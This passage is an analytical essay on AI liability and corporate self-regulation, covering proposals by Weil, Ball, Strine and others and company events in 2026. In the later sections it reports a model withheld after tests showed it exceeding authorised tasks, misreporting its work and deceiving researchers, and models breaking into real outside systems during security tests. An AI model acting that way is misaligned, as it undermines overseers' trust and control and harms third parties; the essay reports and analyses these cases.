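Weil argues that negligence is too narrow a test for the most advanced AI. In a car accident case, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a tiger's owner pays for a bite no matter how strong the cage was. The developer would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had followed best practice, which may not be good enough in a young field.

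Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so beyond a certain point the threat of damages no longer deters developers. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that something far worse could have happened. How well this works depends on how often such accidents happen. If 1,000 of them occurred for every catastrophe, courts could spread across them the cost of a disaster 1,000 times larger than insurance could cover. With only ten, the damages would probably be too small to change what developers do.

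In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI under current law, at least if they see the technology as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence law can still encourage better testing, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that a system's inner workings are not always relevant. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

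*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept oversight. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards could not be sued for harm other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could close down a private body that ignored violations.

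Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so a developer liable for all of them would be liable for almost anything people do. Ball also doubts that lawsuits compensate victims efficiently, since only about half of the money awarded reaches them, compared with an estimated 85 per cent from a US government fund for vaccine injuries. Haykel discusses similar no-fault funds as a third option, which would pay people quickly without deciding who was to blame.

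Weil and Ball disagree less than they first seem to. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, and Ball accepts that a developer should probably face liability if its model escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. They disagree mainly about cases in which a criminal uses a model that its developer had tried to make safe. Weil would make the developer pay, because it knows most about the model's weaknesses. Ball fears that juries without technical knowledge would set the rules for a whole industry, one unusual case at a time.

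In their interviews, slides and open chapter, Powell and Kleiner do not choose between these approaches, and their demands lend support to both. O'Neil's view of the burden of proof favours strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness. Ball's annual audits resemble the financial audits Kleiner had in mind more closely than the AI Act does. But neither proposal would fully satisfy a principle of accountability. A company facing strict liability could settle every case without explaining anything, as long as it could afford to. Under Ball's scheme it would have to explain itself to an auditor, but a fraud victim might be able to sue only a criminal who had disappeared.

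In the foreword to *The AI Dilemma*, the investor Esther Dyson proposes that reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, could price the risks of AI and help to reduce them. A reinsurer sees claims from many companies, so it could charge more for a dangerous practice before every company had suffered an accident of its own. Weil notes that insurers would need better ways to test models before they could set sensible premiums. Ball recalls that uncertainty over lawsuits in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to find affordable cover. Dyson's idea also depends on the law, because a company buys insurance against harm to strangers only if it expects to have to pay for that harm.

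## What should companies do, and can they police themselves?

Powell's research on self-regulation led her to think that companies find it harder to behave responsibly as they grow. She called her model of this the Apex benchmark and subtitled it "A Model of Self-Regulation" on her slides. She described the pressures most fully to CXOTalk, without naming the model.

### How growth wears down responsibility

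A start-up concentrates on growing, and usually takes investors' money to do so. The investors' priorities go into its contracts, and Powell said that the way a company is funded "will absolutely determine the way that you go". The company then has to please those investors, stay ahead of competitors and, if it goes public, please public shareholders too. These pressures require compromises that the founders did not have to make at the beginning. By the time the company is a technology giant, it has made many of them, and its ideals are no longer the ones it started with.

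Suppose a start-up sells software that screens prospective tenants, and promises that a person will review every refusal. The founders can review 50 refusals a week themselves, but for 50,000 they need a department, and a competitor that reviews nothing can charge less. The company stops reviewing the cases that look clear-cut, and later reviews only those in which a tenant complains, so it breaks its promise without anyone having decided to.

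Pressures inside the company add to the problem. In Berrett-Koehler's open chapter, the engineer Casey Cerretani describes how a corporate mission and a set of customers become "an interesting slippery slope". Warnings that don't fit what customers seem to want don't reach executives, partly because of the selective slide presentations that Powell and Kleiner criticize. Leaders also increase secrecy to avoid confronting conflicts of values. As a result, an executive who would have acted on a warning may never receive it.

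Companies sometimes choose not to know about harm. Kleiner told Imaginize World about a woman in the industry whose programs scanned social media and found signs of predatory behaviour and hate speech. She asked the company whether it wanted her to track them. It said no, because it would then be legally liable, and asked for systems that would keep it from hearing about such things. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, but the incentive is plausible, because a company can avoid liability by not looking if liability depends on what it knew.

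Powell's comparison of OpenAI and Google complicates her model, because the larger company was the more careful one. OpenAI was little known in November 2022 and risked little by releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, first. Google had long had similar technology, but it also had billions of users whose trust it could lose, and Powell thought it released its own chatbot, Bard, much more responsibly. But this caution protected Google's brand, and Google lost the public's attention to ChatGPT. Kleiner believes that the desire for a good reputation is generally too weak to withstand other business pressures.

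The benchmark is therefore more convincing as a tendency than as a law. Powell gave CXOTalk no scores or thresholds, so almost any compromise by a large company would seem to confirm it. Better tests are cases in which a company gave up money or a competitive lead to protect outsiders.

### The advice to companies

SupplyChainBrain names standards of practice, monitoring and data governance as the book's remedies but does not explain how to carry them out. Neither Digital Journal nor the authors' interviews and slides list the book's five steps for building accountability.

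Powell and Kleiner describe a "calculus of intentional risk", a method of weighing an AI system's benefits against its risks to people before and during use. On her slides, Powell asks whether a system could damage the organisation's reputation or break regulations, and whether insurance would cover the lawsuits. She also asks how much competitive advantage the organisation would lose by not using AI, and what it is not willing to do to make money. Only the last question directly protects outsiders. The others are about danger to the organisation, so a harm that nobody could trace back to it would hardly count. Powell and Kleiner's book sets the broader aim of reducing harm to the communities where a system operates, even when this is expensive or inconvenient.

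Powell told CXOTalk that every company that had consulted her firm in the previous year kept its analysis of AI risk separate from its overall risk analysis. She wanted companies to combine the two, and warned that keeping them apart would cost a lot of money. The separation also affects accountability. Boards normally use the overall analysis to set budgets and priorities, so a danger recorded only in a technical file usually gets no funding.

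In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, gives boards more specific advice. Strine recommends a board committee for the risks created by the company's main business, since audit committees are already busy with finance. Directors should see the AI at work firsthand. At a bank, they would look at the lending software as both a loan officer and a borrower see it. They would then not have to rely on flattering slides, the problem Powell and Kleiner describe. Strine also wants boards to hear employees' concerns directly and to stop basing pay on sales alone.

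During the CXOTalk interview, Kleiner sent in a question asking how an organisation can credibly show that it is taking risk into account. Powell recommended diverse decision-makers, who deliberate for longer, and consultation with the communities a system will affect. She said that together they should imagine the best and worst outcomes and prepare for the whole range. This would probably improve decisions, but it would not make the organisation's claims credible, because outsiders would still have to take its word that it had done these things.

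### Applying the advice in a hospital

Powell would first have asked whether a hospital that wants software to rank patients for scans needs AI at all. She pointed out that a simple tax return needs only a logic tree, a fixed series of questions. If a few rules about symptoms would rank patients equally well, the hospital should use those.

If they would not, the hospital needs standards for using the software. Knowledge at Wharton's *Operationalize AI Accountability*, a guide for business leaders, begins by defining what a system should do and what it must never do. The hospital could let the software reorder the queue but not make anyone wait longer than three weeks.

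Data governance would mean asking the developer to say whose records it used to train the software. Powell warned that even clean data of known origin often does not represent the people affected. If most of the records came from men over 60, the software might misjudge a woman of 35.

Powell also advised companies to experiment on a small scale. For six months, the hospital could let the software rank patients while doctors still decided who was scanned when. Suppose the comparison shows that the software would have brought 30 patients with tumours forward by two weeks each and delayed two others by six weeks each. The total favours the software, with 60 weeks saved and 12 lost, but the two delayed patients might die. The hospital could protect people like them by paying a doctor to check the lowest-ranked cases every week. The calculus should include that option as well as buying or rejecting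 the software.

Once the software is in use, the hospital would also have to monitor harms that are discovered elsewhere. Another hospital might find a patient's tumour months later, while the first hospital's records showed only that the software had worked normally. Managers would have to look for later cancer diagnoses and compare them with the original rankings.

The results also need to reach the hospital's board. If the results stay in the radiology department, the board may cut the doctor's weekly hours next year without knowing what those hours were for. Yet the hospital could do everything described here and still not tell a patient that the software had delayed her scan.

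### Why advise companies that cannot regulate themselves?

Kleiner told Imaginize World that Powell's short answer in her thesis on self-regulation was no, but her long answer was "there are ways in which we have to". AI is too useful to stop, and the people who use it well are often the same people who do harm with it. He found neither quick, forceful regulation nor a hands-off approach fully acceptable, and noted that governments cannot pay experts as much as private companies can.

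Kleiner is right that some self-regulation is unavoidable. Even the EU's AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and no inspector could attend the hospital's weekly checks. A company has to run many of the tests because it has the system, the data and the staff. But others can also judge the results, and outside pressure is most useful there.

Without that pressure, Powell's advice could do harm. Fathom warns in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that voluntary self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules, and so create an appearance of accountability without the substance. A company with impressive internal procedures can cite them to argue against legislation. Powell told companies to prepare for coming regulation, which makes her advice much safer, but only where the regulation does come.

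Powell praised Salesforce, a business software company, for telling its customers in 2023 that they could not use its services for certain purposes. Kleiner asked how it would enforce these restrictions, and whether it would really cut off a customer whose surveillance software targeted ethnic groups or would allow three strikes. Cerretani has suggested that software sellers go further and never sell to companies that help to cause abuses such as human trafficking. Such a ban would cost the seller revenue, so the pressures Powell described would work against it unless competitors had to follow the same rule.

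### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides the clearest example of those pressures. From 2023 to 2025, its safety policy included a promise not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that this promise virtually disappeared from a revision in February 2026. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is almost exactly what the Apex benchmark predicts. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since one company's pause may protect nobody if the others continue, but it is an argument for a rule that binds all of them.

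Around the same time, Anthropic resisted letting the US government use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Just Security points out that the military had already used an Anthropic model in operations in Venezuela and Iran, so the company's limits had not kept it out of warfare. Still, Anthropic defied a very powerful customer, which one would not expect from the benchmark.

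In April, Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because it feared hackers could use it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic gave selected corporations early access to develop and share defences. This also counts against the benchmark, although Dispatches questions whether the chosen companies, which included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, deserved such trust. Anthropic temporarily gave up some sales, and it alone decided who would be protected first.

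OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in September. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been releasing models very quickly and had planned this one for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Press reports said more bluntly that the model had tried to deceive researchers.

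OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch, even in a fierce race, but weaker evidence that a company will protect outsiders at its own expense. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision, since customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The delay was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself.

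Anthropic's disclosures between July and September are harder to classify. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's openness counts against Powell and Kleiner's expectation that companies will be secretive. The configuration error could be a case of neglected "housekeeping", but Anthropic's account doesn't show that investors or competition caused it. The European Commission is preparing to investigate, which suggests that it doesn't consider the companies'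 own explanations sufficient.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

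If the researchers are right, the case fits the benchmark closely and shows how a company can lose the people who raise warnings. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a reasonable rule, since even a safety researcher can mishandle confidential information. The public statements do not settle which account is true. But other employees have to decide now whether it is safe to speak to an outside evaluator, and they may well stay silent whichever account is true.

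### Who should apply the outside pressure?

Two former OpenAI directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), think only governments can police AI companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the non-profit board stayed in charge to protect the original mission. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they argue that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, and that the arrangement failed. They conclude that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and ask governments to start building effective regulation immediately.

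Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley took part in the conflict they describe, as members of the OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and they then left the board. Their argument is still strong, because OpenAI's structure was meant to remove the pressure that Powell blamed. The board had the formal power to overrule commercial interests, but its most important decision, to dismiss Altman, was reversed. Toner and McCauley claim only that self-governance is unreliable, and the 2026 cases do not refute that, because a company that shelves one model may release the next.

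Strine agrees with much of Powell's diagnosis. Large investors press managers for immediate returns, and managers who fail to deliver may lose their jobs. Strine writes that in a badly refereed football match, even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. Strine would make companies strictly liable at first and treat ignorance of how their AI works as "the exact opposite of a defense". Companies would then lose the incentive to stay ignorant, like the one in Kleiner's story that did not want to hear of abuse. If a thinly funded subsidiary caused the harm, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to a company able to pay. Strine also wants limits on corporate political spending, because companies should not be able to buy influence over the rules they must obey.

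Hadfield and Clark (2023) worry that governments lack technical knowledge, so in *Regulatory Markets* they propose that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Unlike Ball's voluntary scheme, theirs would be compulsory, so a company could not leave when a competitor pulled ahead. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, so the argument that self-regulation is not enough has support inside the industry.

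Just Security's article expresses distrust of governments as well as companies, citing officials who used online safety to justify censorship. It proposes independent bodies that answer to the public interest. These bodies would have binding powers and several sources of funding, and would act before harm occurs. They would choose their own members, including engineers, health specialists and people harmed by technology, from open nominations. They would publish how companies responded to their decisions and give their findings to investors.

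The model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The proposal comes from a founding member of the board, who is frank about its faults. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the board's only funder. The board's general recommendations do not bind the company, but its rulings on individual cases do. For example, the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams, and Meta reversed course.

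However, restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, while blocking a new model could cost an AI company billions. A company that accepts oversight voluntarily can also withdraw from it, as Anthropic withdrew its promise. An independent body would need legal backing to survive a decision to block a model. With a legal right to see internal records, it could have read the three researchers' messages to METR and told the public whether OpenAI's explanation was true.
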